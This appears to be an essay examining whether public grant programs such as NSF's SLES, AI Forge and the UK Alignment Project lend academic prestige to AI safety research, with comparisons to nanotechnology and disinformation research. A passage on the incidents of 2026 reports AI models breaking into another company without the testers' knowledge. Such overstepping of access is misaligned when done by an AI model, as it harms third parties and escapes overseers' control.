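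One explanation is that most researchers had made up their minds by 2019. Another lies in the words "relative to today", if later surveys kept them. Suppose a researcher wants a share *s* of AI research to go to safety and thinks the current share is *c*. She will answer "more" only if

*s* > *c*.

As the field grows, *c* rises, and fewer people should answer "more" unless they also want a larger share than before. A steady 70 percent could therefore mean that support has grown. A successful grant program could also lower the figure by giving some researchers as much safety work as they wanted. This kind of question is a poor measure of the effect of grants, whichever side uses it.

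AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and it analyzed 1,580 replies. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent in 2023. The survey may underrepresent researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

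Those answers also suggest a reason for the change that has nothing to do with any funder. Respondents in 2022 expected an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the 2024 survey. Researchers who now expect such machines 17 years sooner have a reason to take safety more seriously.

A poll from October 2026 is more recent but much weaker evidence. Cybernews, a technology publication, questioned 103 AI researchers online between October 1 and 9, and almost 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or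 stopping. This is probably the same poll, with the higher figure including those who wanted development stopped. A sample of about 100 volunteers is a poor guide to the profession's views, and wanting to slow AI companies down is different from wanting to fund safety research.

In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how much they trusted various organizations to shape AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations scored above 2, while the American and Chinese governments scored relatively low. Respondents who worked in the United States gave its military 0.73. This low trust in government helps this side of the argument, but it bears only loosely on SLES, because a researcher may distrust politicians with AI and still respect an NSF panel of her peers. It is more relevant to AI Forge, because DARPA, which runs it, is part of the Defense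 Department.

### Approval and professional reward

None of the survey questions described here asked respondents whether they would hire a safety researcher, support one for tenure or advise a student to become one. A professor can say in a survey that safety research deserves higher priority without giving anything up, but a department that hires in one area gives up a hire in another. She can want more safety research and still prefer to give her own department's next job to someone in computer vision.

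The order of events does not settle the question either. If opinion improved from 2015 to 2022 without government programs, they were not necessary for that improvement, but they could still have added to it afterwards. The 32 percent who did not ask for more safety research in 2019 may include people whom a public grant would persuade, and a few of them on a promotion committee could matter more than a large majority elsewhere. Showing that government grants added nothing would require knowing how the subject would have fared after 2023 without them.

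Supporters of government funding can also reply that researchers approved of the less controversial half of the subject, such as making self-driving cars reliable, which almost everyone wants. In 2019 respondents ranked the safety of autonomous vehicles and the prevention of critical system failures among their top five concerns. They rated the importance of "value alignment", which the survey defined as AI systems that are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values, fairly high but lower than the American public did.

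Hostility to work on extreme risks was easy to find. Yampolskiy collected terms critics had used for it, including "pseudoscientific", "nonsense" and "Terminator-like fantasies". He also reported that senior researchers who feared a paper on deliberately malicious AI might harm funding for AI research had contacted its authors. He chose his examples to document skepticism, so they show that contempt existed but not how common it was. Still, an assistant professor might reasonably worry about even a few such colleagues.

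By late 2024 the reply was harder to defend in its original form. About half of the respondents to that year's survey put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10 percent or more, so the worry was no longer confined to a fringe. They may still have doubted that anyone could do good research on it. But the reply also creates a problem for its proponents, because if extreme-risk research was the part that lacked respect, SLES was an indirect way to help. Few of the first SLES projects were clearly about generative AI. The Alignment Project is a better candidate, since its subject is much closer to the work that critics mocked.

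### The incidents of 2026

In late July 2026, less than six months after the first Alignment Project grants and the launch of the AI Forge program, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its race toward superintelligence.

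According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, people who predict a catastrophe from AI had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. These events brought their fears to the general public's attention. If a computer science department becomes more willing to hire in AI safety in 2027, its members will certainly have read the news but may not have noticed the new grants.

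Comparing countries with and without grant programs would not easily separate the effect of the grants from that of the news, which reached everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for safety hiring rises by 12 percentage points in a country with a new program and by 10 points in one without. The program's estimated effect would be 2 points. With separate samples of 500 researchers in each country before and after, the margin of error on that estimate would be about 8 points, too large to detect such an effect. The Alignment Project would also blur the comparison because it funds researchers abroad.

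Comparing grant winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would be more reliable, because both groups experienced the same incidents, but it could detect only a grant's effect on its recipient. Even that effect could shrink if the incidents make universities and companies eager to hire anyone who knows the field, because unsuccessful applicants would find good jobs too. A grant may then appear to have made little difference, even if it would have greatly helped the recipient's career in a quieter year.

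The first SLES projects had more than two years to affect careers before the Hugging Face breach. Their effect is also hard to isolate, because NSF launched the program within months of ChatGPT's release and just before Hinton left Google. Governments may also respond to the incidents by spending more on safety research. Later grants would then partly result from the rise in attention, so a correlation between funding and academic standing would not show that the funding came first.

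## The case that government endorsement dilutes a field and can be withdrawn

Some members of the AI safety community expected NSF funding to raise the field's prestige but opposed it because they thought prestige would attract weaker work that would also be called AI safety. Another objection is that a government can stop endorsing a subject, and researchers who built careers on its support may then lose standing as well as money.

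### The objections of 2022

Larks raised the worry about weaker work in a comment on Murphy's post. EA funders offered simple applications, fast decisions, evaluators who knew the field, and funding predictable enough to build a career on. NSF took more than six months to decide and could still reject the application. Larks therefore expected many strong safety researchers to stay with EA funders, leaving NSF mostly with academics in related fields who could "reframe their research" as safety. This is relabeling, or describing unchanged work in a new field's terms to qualify for its money. Larks thought the same had happened in AI ethics but gave no examples.

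Larks also doubted that NSF's reviewers would notice, because they might have impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem. Such reviewers are persuasive to a skeptical professor because they come from outside the field, but this also makes them easier to mislead about what belongs in it.

The prediction about applicants is less convincing. If an NSF grant brings prestige, as Larks agreed it would, a strong university researcher has a reason to apply despite the delay. She could also take EA money for one project and NSF money for another. The prediction fits independent researchers better, since they have less use for academic prestige.

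Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called NSF's involvement "likely net-negative for the world". When Murphy asked why, he gave a short list of reasons that he described as very rough. Like Larks, he thought the field already had plenty of money. He had also talked to several people at EA and alignment organizations that had accepted government grants, and he believed they all regretted it because the money had distorted their research. He didn't name them, so it is hard to know how much weight his account deserves. People at such organizations may also find a federal grant more confining than professors would, and professors who were happy with their NSF grants had less reason to be in those conversations.

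Habryka listed nanotechnology as a field that funders like NSF had derailed, and he expected NSF's involvement to attract hostile and disruptive people to AI safety. His last point was the only one on his list in which the field's success in gaining respect would do the damage directly. He worried that highly respected research on the dangers of advanced AI could make governments or companies race to build it. He thought *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on those dangers, might have done harm in this way, though he said he was still confused about this point.

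Murphy accepted that NSF money might dilute the field but thought the chance of more good research was worth some waste. He suggested asking NSF to fund only a narrow topic such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its behavior. Most alignment researchers seemed to agree it was useful, and he thought a concrete, experimental subject left less room for drift. He also noticed that some objections came from a general distrust of academic research, which choosing a different topic would not resolve.

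NSF went partway toward this suggestion, though there is no evidence that Murphy influenced it. The SLES synopsis mentions reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find unexpected behavior that ordinary testing would miss. But the call was broad, and applicants could ignore this option.

Larks's doubts about the size of NSF's contribution also weaken the dilution argument. Larks could not imagine NSF spending even 2 percent of its budget, or $170 million, on AI safety in 2023. SLES's planned spending was later far below that, and below what Open Philanthropy alone was already spending. A program too small to matter financially can't fill the field with relabeled projects, unless many academics relabel their work as AI safety without winning a grant.

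Larks and Murphy could both be right about the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects carry the name "AI safety" and all of them address the problem. A new program adds 20 more like them, along with 130 relabeled projects. The field now has 20 percent more relevant work, as Murphy hoped, but only 120 of its 250 projects, or 48 percent, fit the name. A department chair who knows only the name can't pick out and ignore the other 130, as an expert could. The chair may well think better of AI safety after seeing 130 competent papers on control theory, so dilution could improve the name's academic standing while doing little for the problem it originally described.

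### What happened to nanotechnology

Something like this happened to nanotechnology. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces the American field from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and the press. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the word in a 1986 book about machines that would build products molecule by molecule. He foresaw enormous benefits from these machines, but also great danger if they could copy themselves. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to inform the public about both. In the late 1980s, the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology mostly considered it science fiction.

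Scientists soon gave the word "nanotechnology" a different meaning. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory used it for making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometers (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter). Plenty of existing chemistry and physics fit that definition. The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, became the field's best-known scientific advocate. He later acknowledged that Drexler had inspired him but rejected the idea of self-replicating machines.

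The new definition was also politically useful. Congress was doubling the budget of the National Institutes of Health over five years, while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was one way to get elected officials excited about the physical sciences. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for nanotechnology between fiscal years 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

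Much of the research this money supported would once have been called something else. Schummer and Baird wrote in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I* (2004) that fifteen years earlier, people would have associated making materials at the nanoscale with synthetic chemistry or materials science. By 2004, researchers in almost all the natural and engineering sciences were doing some nanotechnology. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted 378 papers with the prefix "nano" in their titles in 1990, 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. The number of NSF grants with the prefix in their titles rose from a few dozen at most around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003.

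These counts don't show how much of the work was new and how much was relabeled, and a fourfold jump in one year might partly reflect a change in the database. Bennett and Sarewitz thought the jump, which came nine years before Clinton's announcement, was most likely a response to growing interest among federal funders. Habryka's account gives government too large a part, because scientists had been changing the meaning of the word since 1987 and federal money then rewarded the change.

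Grodal (2018) studied five communities in the field and found that futurists and government officials had at first widened the field's boundaries themselves to bring in money and attention. After scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers claimed membership, the futurists and officials tried to narrow the definition again to keep some of them out. On this account, the futurists and officials helped cause the dilution they later resisted.

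Companies used the label loosely too. In *Hedging your bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley (2013) cite an earlier count of 1,682 firms in nanotechnology directories, of which only 298, about 18 percent, could do nanotechnology. They interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms between 2004 and 2006 and found that 31 of the firms worked at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometers. Among executives at those 31 firms, 46 percent consistently claimed the label, compared with 25 percent at the other firms. A claim therefore multiplied the odds that a firm had the technology by only about 1.8, and the sample was too small to rule out that the two were unrelated.

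More than half of the executives whose firms did have the technology avoided the label or used it only with some audiences. One left "nano" out of his company's name because he thought it would suggest that the firm had nothing valuable to sell. Another used her company's full name when she wanted to create excitement and its initials when she didn't. If professors behave similarly, those with the best claim to a crowded label may find it less appealing. That is a guess, though, because executives have to impress investors and customers, who cannot judge the technology as well as a researcher's colleagues can.

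The physical sciences gained from this, while Drexler's community lost. Peterson complained in 1998 that "wannabes looking for funding" were adopting attractive terms, and her institute began looking for new terms. By 2005 it had stopped emphasizing self-replicating machines and adopted the broader mission of making nanotechnology beneficial.

Whether the field was harmed depends on whether molecular manufacturing deserved the money. If Smalley was right that self-replicating machines were unrealistic, the public lost little when scientists took the name "nanotechnology" for other research. If Drexler was right, a multibillion-dollar program bypassed the research that the name had led people to expect. *Bounding an emerging technology* notes that deciding whose research counts as nanotechnology affects funding and legislation, so the dispute had practical consequences. The histories of the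 field show who won the argument over the word, but they do not establish that government derailed a promising science.

AI safety differs from nanotechnology in two ways that make a similar outcome less likely. Drexler's community could offer only small grants and prizes, whereas EA donors can keep funding the work they consider central, however NSF defines safety. Bengio and Hinton, among the most famous AI scientists, have also adopted the main fear of AI safety's founders, while Smalley, one of the most famous nanotechnology scientists, rejected Drexler's.

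### NSF and disinformation research

In 2022, Dori-Hacohen cited disinformation research, a 2021 Convergence Accelerator topic, as the example for AI safety to follow. By 2025, the field had become a better example of the risk that government endorsement can be withdrawn.

Before the change of government, Republicans in Congress had already attacked the field and researchers had faced lawsuits. In 2023, the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation reported on several of NSF's misinformation grants. According to its later account of a House Judiciary Committee report, the manager of the part of the Convergence Accelerator that dealt with misinformation then suggested in an email that NSF take videos about the projects off YouTube. Both the outlet and the committee's Republican majority were hostile to the research, but if the account is accurate, at least one official was already wary of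 showing the agency's support publicly.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against what he called federal censorship. On April 18, NSF (2025) published a new statement of priorities and began terminating grants. The agency said it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation or disinformation that "could be used to infringe" on Americans' free speech. The statement was signed by NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan, who had said that the agency's work on AI safety sent a clear message to researchers.

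*Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025) reported in mid-May that NSF had cut more than 1,400 grants worth over $1 billion. Most dealt with diversity, equity and inclusion, but scores dealt with online content. Officials contended that the research had led to censorship of conservatives. Myers found no evidence of this, and none of the grant abstracts that The New York Times reviewed called for censorship.

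NSF's choices were sometimes hard to explain even by its own criteria. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on getting around censorship in China. He suspected that officials had seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it. NSF still listed AI as a priority, but AI projects lost grants too. Wustrow's colleague Casey Fiesler lost one for teaching people about AI, which she told Miller and Zimmer (2025) was the one she had "thought was totally safe". She suspected that the word "misinformation" was the reason. The Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant for a tool to detect AI-generated videos and photos.

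Researchers could not easily turn to another agency either. The National Institutes of Health canceled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, and the Pentagon cut funding for a social science program it had run since 2008. These agencies answer to the same president, so having several of them protects researchers who depend on public money less than it might seem.

### The lawsuits

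Most courts declined to order NSF to restore the grants. A group of states sued in May 2025, and a federal judge in New York denied them an injunction on August 1. The judge thought the court probably had no jurisdiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. National Science Foundation*. The states dropped the case later that month. In September, a Washington judge denied several academic groups early relief, partly because a different court handles claims over lost federal funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academic Groups Denied Early Relief Over Science Agency Grants* (2025).

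Researchers at the University of California did better at first. In June 2025 a district court ordered NSF to reinstate grants it had ended by form letter, and NSF restored 114 awards. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit reversed the order for researchers who complained of receiving an unexplained form letter, because it saw their claim as essentially a contract dispute. It upheld the order for researchers whose grants the agencies had ended over perceived support for diversity or environmental justice, because those terminations probably violated the First Amendment. A misinformation researcher could make a similar free speech argument, but the surviving part of the court order covers terminations under the president's diversity orders.

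In July 2026, NSF and several other agencies in the case agreed that they had chosen grants to end because the grants expressed, or seemed to express, "viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a page by Farella Braun + Martel, one of the firms representing the researchers. Another ruling that month limited the government's power to end grants by citing changed priorities, though Times Higher Education's *Trump can't cite changed priorities to terminate grants* (2026) noted that a proposed federal rule might undo it.

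Even a complete victory in court would have restored only existing awards. No ruling so far has required NSF to open a new program on disinformation, and the agency's 2025 policy is to return proposals that do not fit its priorities. The terminations have also continued. Grant Witness (2026), a nonprofit that tracks them, counted 19 new terminations at NSF in April and May 2026.

### The researchers' standing

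NSF told the researchers that their projects no longer matched its priorities, and it refused to hear appeals on the grounds that it had not accused them of any fault they could dispute. A colleague who understands this has little reason to think less of them. If NSF chose which grants to cancel by subject, a strong researcher was as likely to lose one as a weak researcher in the same field. The loss is therefore not evidence of a researcher's ability, and she still won the original competition for the grant.

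The damage to the subject was probably greater. A department deciding whether to hire someone who studies misinformation now knows that NSF is unlikely to support her. In Suchman's terms, the subject lost much of its pragmatic legitimacy, because it no longer served the department's interest in grants. It may have kept its moral legitimacy among academics who still think the research is sound and important. Some of them may even respect it more for having come under political attack. Surveys of hiring committees before and after April 2025 could test this, but the evidence so far is mainly individual accounts.

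A grant termination can involve little money. Adam Berinsky and David Rand of MIT had an $881,188 award, according to The Tech's *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants* (2025). It began in July 2021, and NSF ended it about ten weeks before it was due to finish. NSF could save only what they had not yet spent, but it still signaled to everyone in the field that the topic was unwelcome. NSF also waived the usual public summary of results, so the grant left less of a public record.

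Junior researchers had more to lose. Maddy Jalbert, a postdoctoral fellow who tested ways to counter online misinformation, lost her NSF fellowship eight months into a two-year appointment, according to a post reproduced by Eos, a science magazine. Berinsky and Rand already had professorships, but someone at Jalbert's stage needs the remaining sixteen months to produce the papers that would get her one, so losing the funding can also hurt her academic standing.

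The California researchers claimed that the terminations had harmed their reputations, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this as one of several injuries that entitled them to sue. The court relied on their allegations, without any measurement of what colleagues thought. The six named plaintiffs worked on subjects other than AI safety, such as water management and the papers of Mark Twain.

Private support can also be withdrawn. The FTX Future Fund disappeared within a year, and Myers reported that social media companies which had once supported misinformation research had backed away from policing content. But public money brought a particular political risk, because many conservatives believed that the government had used researchers as proxies to restrict speech, and they could cite a federal grant as evidence. This makes Habryka's vague warning about hostile people seem more convincing than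 his remarks on nanotechnology.

### From "safety" to "security"

Officials have treated AI safety more gently. NSF closed SLES to new applicants without condemning the subject. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The same year, the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which later joined the work on AI Forge.

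The word "safety" does not appear in NSF's announcement of AI Forge, though much of the content is familiar from SLES.

| | SLES, 2023 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models | Interpret a model's internal logic to find behavior that testing misses | Make a system's behavior and decisions understandable to people |
| Evidence of reliability | Precise safety guarantees, supported by analysis and by tests or proof | Verifiable evidence that a model's behavior is bounded and reliable |
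| Difficult conditions | Extreme events and unforeseen hazards | Deliberate attack by an adversary |
| Main reason given | Larger AI systems in high-stakes uses | National security |

In one respect, AI Forge comes closer than SLES did to the fears that critics once mocked. NSF and DARPA want it to fund research that lays the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems", and the SLES synopsis has nothing so direct. Research on medical devices or power grids fits AI Forge less well, unless the applicant can connect it to national security. Part of the more controversial work in AI safety therefore has a dedicated program, which the more conventional part no longer has.

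The British name change supports the same conclusion. The institute dropped "safety" from its name before it launched the Alignment Project, Britain's largest public commitment to academic alignment research. A researcher who looked only at the new name might have wrongly concluded that Britain had lost interest in safety.

When NSF terminated grants for research on diversity, officials objected to the work itself. One of the president's 2025 orders told them to remove diversity principles from federal activities "under whatever name they may appear", so researchers could not protect themselves by choosing new words. With AI safety, officials dropped the word "safety" but continued to ask for much of the work. The evidence so far suggests that they have renamed their endorsement of technical research on interpretability, control and robustness rather than withdrawn it, though in the United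 States that evidence comes from AI Forge's plans, not its awards.

The new name also changes what the government is endorsing. NSF and DARPA expect AI Forge to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, so a grant from it is weak evidence that the government shares a researcher's worry about losing control of AI. Habryka's fear of an arms race is more relevant to AI Forge than to SLES, although there is no evidence that either program has contributed to one.

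Frequent name changes probably also make it harder for a subject to be taken for granted. Someone who started a faculty job in 2023 could have applied to NSF for "safe learning-enabled systems" in her first year and to DARPA for "AI control" in her third or fourth, with nearly the same research plan. She can truthfully describe her work either way, like the executives who used "nano" with some audiences and avoided it with others. Either grant would help her own record but give her department little reason to advertise its next job in "AI safety".

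## Whether a funder's name changes how research is judged

The skeptical professor in the earlier example changes his mind about a project when he learns who paid for it. Medical researchers have tested whether real readers do this by showing people the same research under different funders' names. Most of these experiments are about drug companies. No experiment, in AI safety or any other field, seems to compare a government grant with a foundation grant, so the case that government grants give research special credibility depends on indirect evidence.

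### Drug trials with different funding labels

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues wrote 27 summaries of imaginary drug trials, one for each combination of three drugs, three levels of scientific rigor and three funding statements. The funding statements named either no funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is the US government's medical research agency, or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. They approached 503 internists, and 269 took part. Each read three summaries, covering every level of rigor and every funding statement once.

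The company label made the physicians more skeptical. Compared with naming no funder, it lowered the odds that they would rate a trial as highly rigorous by 37 percent, according to the results quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*. It lowered the odds of confidence in the results by 29 percent and of willingness to prescribe the drug by 32 percent. If a physician had a 50 percent chance of being willing to prescribe the drug with no funder named, the label would reduce that chance to about 40 percent. The physicians could tell strong methods from weak ones, but the label made even large, well-designed trials less credible to them, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) at Harvard Law School.

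The NIH label is more relevant to government grants. It inspired the most confidence of the three, according to NEJM Clinician. Science-Based Medicine reports that physicians were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. If that figure is also an odds ratio, the NIH label multiplied the odds of prescribing, compared with no label, by about

0.68 ÷ 0.5 = 1.36.

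That would raise an even chance to about 58 percent. If this estimate is as precise as the one for the company label, its 95 percent range runs from about 0.98 to 1.88, which just includes 1, the value for no effect. The penalty for company money is therefore better established than the bonus for public money.

Even the penalty is hard to attribute to the funder alone, because the company label also disclosed the lead author's financial ties. The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). Some may have answered as they thought a careful doctor should.

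Two similar experiments produced weaker results. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists who learned that a company had funded a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic did not rate the results as clearly less reliable or relevant. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive outcome. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. Neither experiment rules out a small effect.

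Physicians can have good reasons to discount company-funded research. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* notes that readers cannot easily tell whether a company withheld data, left unfavorable results unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. A rigorous study design doesn't remove those doubts. The article also warns against assuming that other sponsors have no conflicts. A foundation worried about AI has no product to sell, but readers might still wonder whether its grantees would publish results that made the danger look smaller.

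A trusted agency may also fail to make a whole subject respectable. David Gorski, a surgeon, claims in the Science-Based Medicine article that supporters of alternative medicine backed creating an NIH center for it because doctors trusted the NIH. He cites research the center funded as evidence that NIH money doesn't guarantee good science, and he wonders whether doctors trust the agency too much. He is a committed critic of alternative medicine, so he may be harder to persuade than most doctors. Still, his reaction shows that an agency can lose some credibility by running a program for a doubtful subject, without making the subject more credible.

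### A company, a government agency and a nonprofit

*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) came closer to comparing government with private nonprofits, but it varied who would carry out the research, not who would pay for it. The researchers recruited American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 526 participants read about a planned study of trans fats in food. In the second, 627 read about a planned study of genetically modified grain.

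Each participant saw one of the 15 possible combinations of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a federal health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. Participants rated how fairly the partners would conduct the research, for example whether the partners would hide unwelcome findings. Participants also rated whether they would use the results to choose their diet, share them and want the government to pay attention to them. Besley and colleagues call this acceptance of the results "perceived legitimacy", which differs from a topic's standing among academics.

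The table shows how much each partner changed the ratings, on scales from 1 to 7. The figures for acceptance combine a partner's direct effect with its effect through perceived fairness.

| Partner added | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grain | Acceptance, trans fats | Acceptance, modified grain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food company | −0.92 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.53 |
| University | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.25 |
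| Government agency | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Nonprofit | +0.41 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.15 |

People thought the research would be fairer with the nonprofit involved, while the government agency made almost no difference to perceived fairness. The two raised acceptance by similar amounts. In the versions of the trans fat experiment with only one partner, the agency scored 4.91 for fairness and 4.84 for acceptance, compared with 5.42 and 4.79 for the nonprofit. In the second experiment, the agency scored higher on acceptance and slightly lower on fairness. None of these differences was statistically significant, and each group had only 32 to 43 people.

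These results do not suggest that the public generally prefers government research. They are weaker evidence about professors, who know more about how agencies and foundations choose projects. Besley and colleagues also deliberately chose organizations that students in an earlier test had liked better than similar ones, so a less popular nonprofit or agency might have done worse.

The experiments are also relevant to the Alignment Project, which combines a government's name with money from AI companies. When the topic was trans fats, a partnership of the agency, the university and the nonprofit scored 5.29 for fairness without Kellogg's and 4.56 with it. Including Kellogg's clearly lowered scores on average across all the combinations, so respectable partners did not cancel its effect. In a third experiment, 69 percent of the people who read about a partnership with Kellogg's described the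 company as a problematic partner. A professor who notices that OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money might react the same way. The effect would probably be smaller, because Kellogg's would have helped do the research, while OpenAI says it does not even intervene in choosing the projects.

### Federal grants and money from other funders

If outsiders take a public grant as evidence that a department is good, private funders should be more willing to support the department after it wins one. This is hard to test because good departments attract every kind of funder anyway. A department that hires a famous professor may receive more money from NSF and from foundations in the same year, even if NSF and the foundations ignore each other's decisions.

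Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, tried to deal with this by comparing changes in funding. They followed 3,460 science fields at 266 American universities from 2010 to 2014, treating computer science at one university, for example, as one unit. In simplified form, they estimated *β* in

change in nonprofit funding = *β* × change in federal funding + other factors,

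with both changes roughly in percentages. Looking at changes removes the influence of anything permanent about a department, such as a long-standing reputation. They also used federal funding from earlier years to predict its current changes, and relied on the predicted part to reduce the influence of events that affected several funders at once. The other factors included money from industry and from state and local government.

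A 1 percent increase in federal funding was associated with increases of 0.41 percent in nonprofit funding, 0.47 percent in industry funding and 0.22 percent in state and local funding. These increases are modest in dollars because the federal government supplied 63 percent of university research money, while each of the other three sources supplied 5 or 6 percent. At those average shares, an extra federal dollar was associated with about 3 or 4 cents more nonprofit funding.

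By the same conversion, an extra dollar from industry was associated with roughly 14 cents of nonprofit money in the study's main analysis and about 4 cents in an alternative one. Dollar for dollar, federal money therefore had no clear advantage over company money. The study did not estimate whether nonprofit grants attract federal ones, which would help test whether a public funder's name has a special effect.

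Lanahan and colleagues do not claim that federal money caused the increases. They used earlier funding figures to help separate cause from coincidence, but their results failed a standard test of whether those figures were suitable. That test is unreliable with as many figures as they used. Their method also cannot fully remove the effect of a lasting improvement in a department. For example, a famous professor who arrived in 2011 could have attracted more federal money that year and more foundation money for years afterward.

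For computer science, which they grouped with mathematics, they found no reliable relationship overall. Among departments in the top quarter for research spending, however, a 1 percent increase in federal money was associated with about 1.1 percent more nonprofit money and 1.2 percent more industry money. These departments' opinions matter most for the standing of AI safety. But deep learning also began to succeed between 2010 and 2014, and public agencies and companies may simply have become interested in the same laboratories.

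In *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D*, Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2009) estimated a larger effect, with an extra federal dollar for the life sciences bringing in 33 cents from other sources. They suggested that other funders may read a successful federal application as a sign of quality. That is plausible, but a new federally funded laboratory also makes a department more useful to companies and foundations, even those that don't care who judged the application.

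*Estimating the Effects of Federal Research Funding on Universities* (Payne and Siow, 1998) tries to separate the effect of federal money from differences in research quality. It compares 71 research universities from 1972 to 1994 according to whether their graduates sat on the congressional committees that allocate federal spending. An alumnus who joins such a committee can help a university get money without making its researchers any better. The paper uses this method to study publications, citations, patents and salaries.

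*Measuring the Effect of Federal Research Funding on Private Donations* (Payne, 2001) found that federal research funding increased private donations to research universities. Payne also noted that universities had become more involved in the politics of federal funding, which complicates the signaling explanation. Donors who know that a university got its money through a friendly member of Congress can infer little about its quality from the funding, and donors who don't know this may wrongly take the funding as a sign of merit. Donors may also respond to the research the money pays for without considering which agency funded it.

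In *Research grants crowding out and crowding in donations to higher education*, Gannaway, Heutel and Price examined every private donation to one large public university from 1938 to 2012. They found that NSF research grants increased the number of donations but reduced their average size, and found no such effects for other federal research funding. If any federal grant reassured donors, the other agencies' grants should have had a similar effect. The difference could reflect NSF's reputation or the kind of research it supports. The study covers only one university, and its donors are unlikely to judge AI safety the way a computer science department would.

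### Appointment by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The strongest counterexample to the idea that public funding carries a special credential is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation that supports leading biomedical scientists. It chooses its "investigators" through open competitions, and nearly everyone on the selection committee belongs to the National Academy of Sciences. The winners keep their university jobs, receive large research budgets and add HHMI's name to their affiliation.

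*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, working paper 2012, journal version 2014) tests whether being appointed a Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator changes how other scientists treat the winner's work. The title refers to the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", in which famous scientists get more credit than obscure ones for the same contribution. HHMI's money could improve the papers a winner writes after appointment, so the study concentrates on papers from before it. The appointment could have changed the attention and respect those papers received, but could not have improved the papers themselves.

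The researchers began with 424 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003. They matched 3,636 of these scientists' earlier papers, about half of the total, with papers by winners of early-career prizes. The papers in each pair had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had a similar number of authors, and had been cited at nearly the same rate until the appointment. If other scientists ignored the honor, the two papers should have continued to be cited at similar rates.

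Across the whole sample, papers by scientists who won HHMI appointments gained only slightly more citations than matched papers, and the difference soon faded. Papers published in the year before appointment gained more, about 24 extra citations over ten years, or roughly 35 percent above the matched papers' average of 68. News reports on the journal version give a smaller figure. MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity* puts the increase at 12 percent, and The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump* applies that figure to papers published just before appointment. The journal version may have used a different calculation, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

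The gain was larger when readers had less other evidence of a paper's quality. Papers in less prestigious journals gained about twice as much as those in more prestigious ones. The effect was also concentrated in papers that covered newer topics or drew on several fields. Younger and less frequently cited winners benefited more than their most eminent colleagues. An assistant professor working on AI safety fits much of this description, because the subject is new, draws on several fields and is unfamiliar to many senior colleagues. But even the less eminent winners were already outstanding scientists, so the study provides little evidence about an ordinary candidate for tenure.

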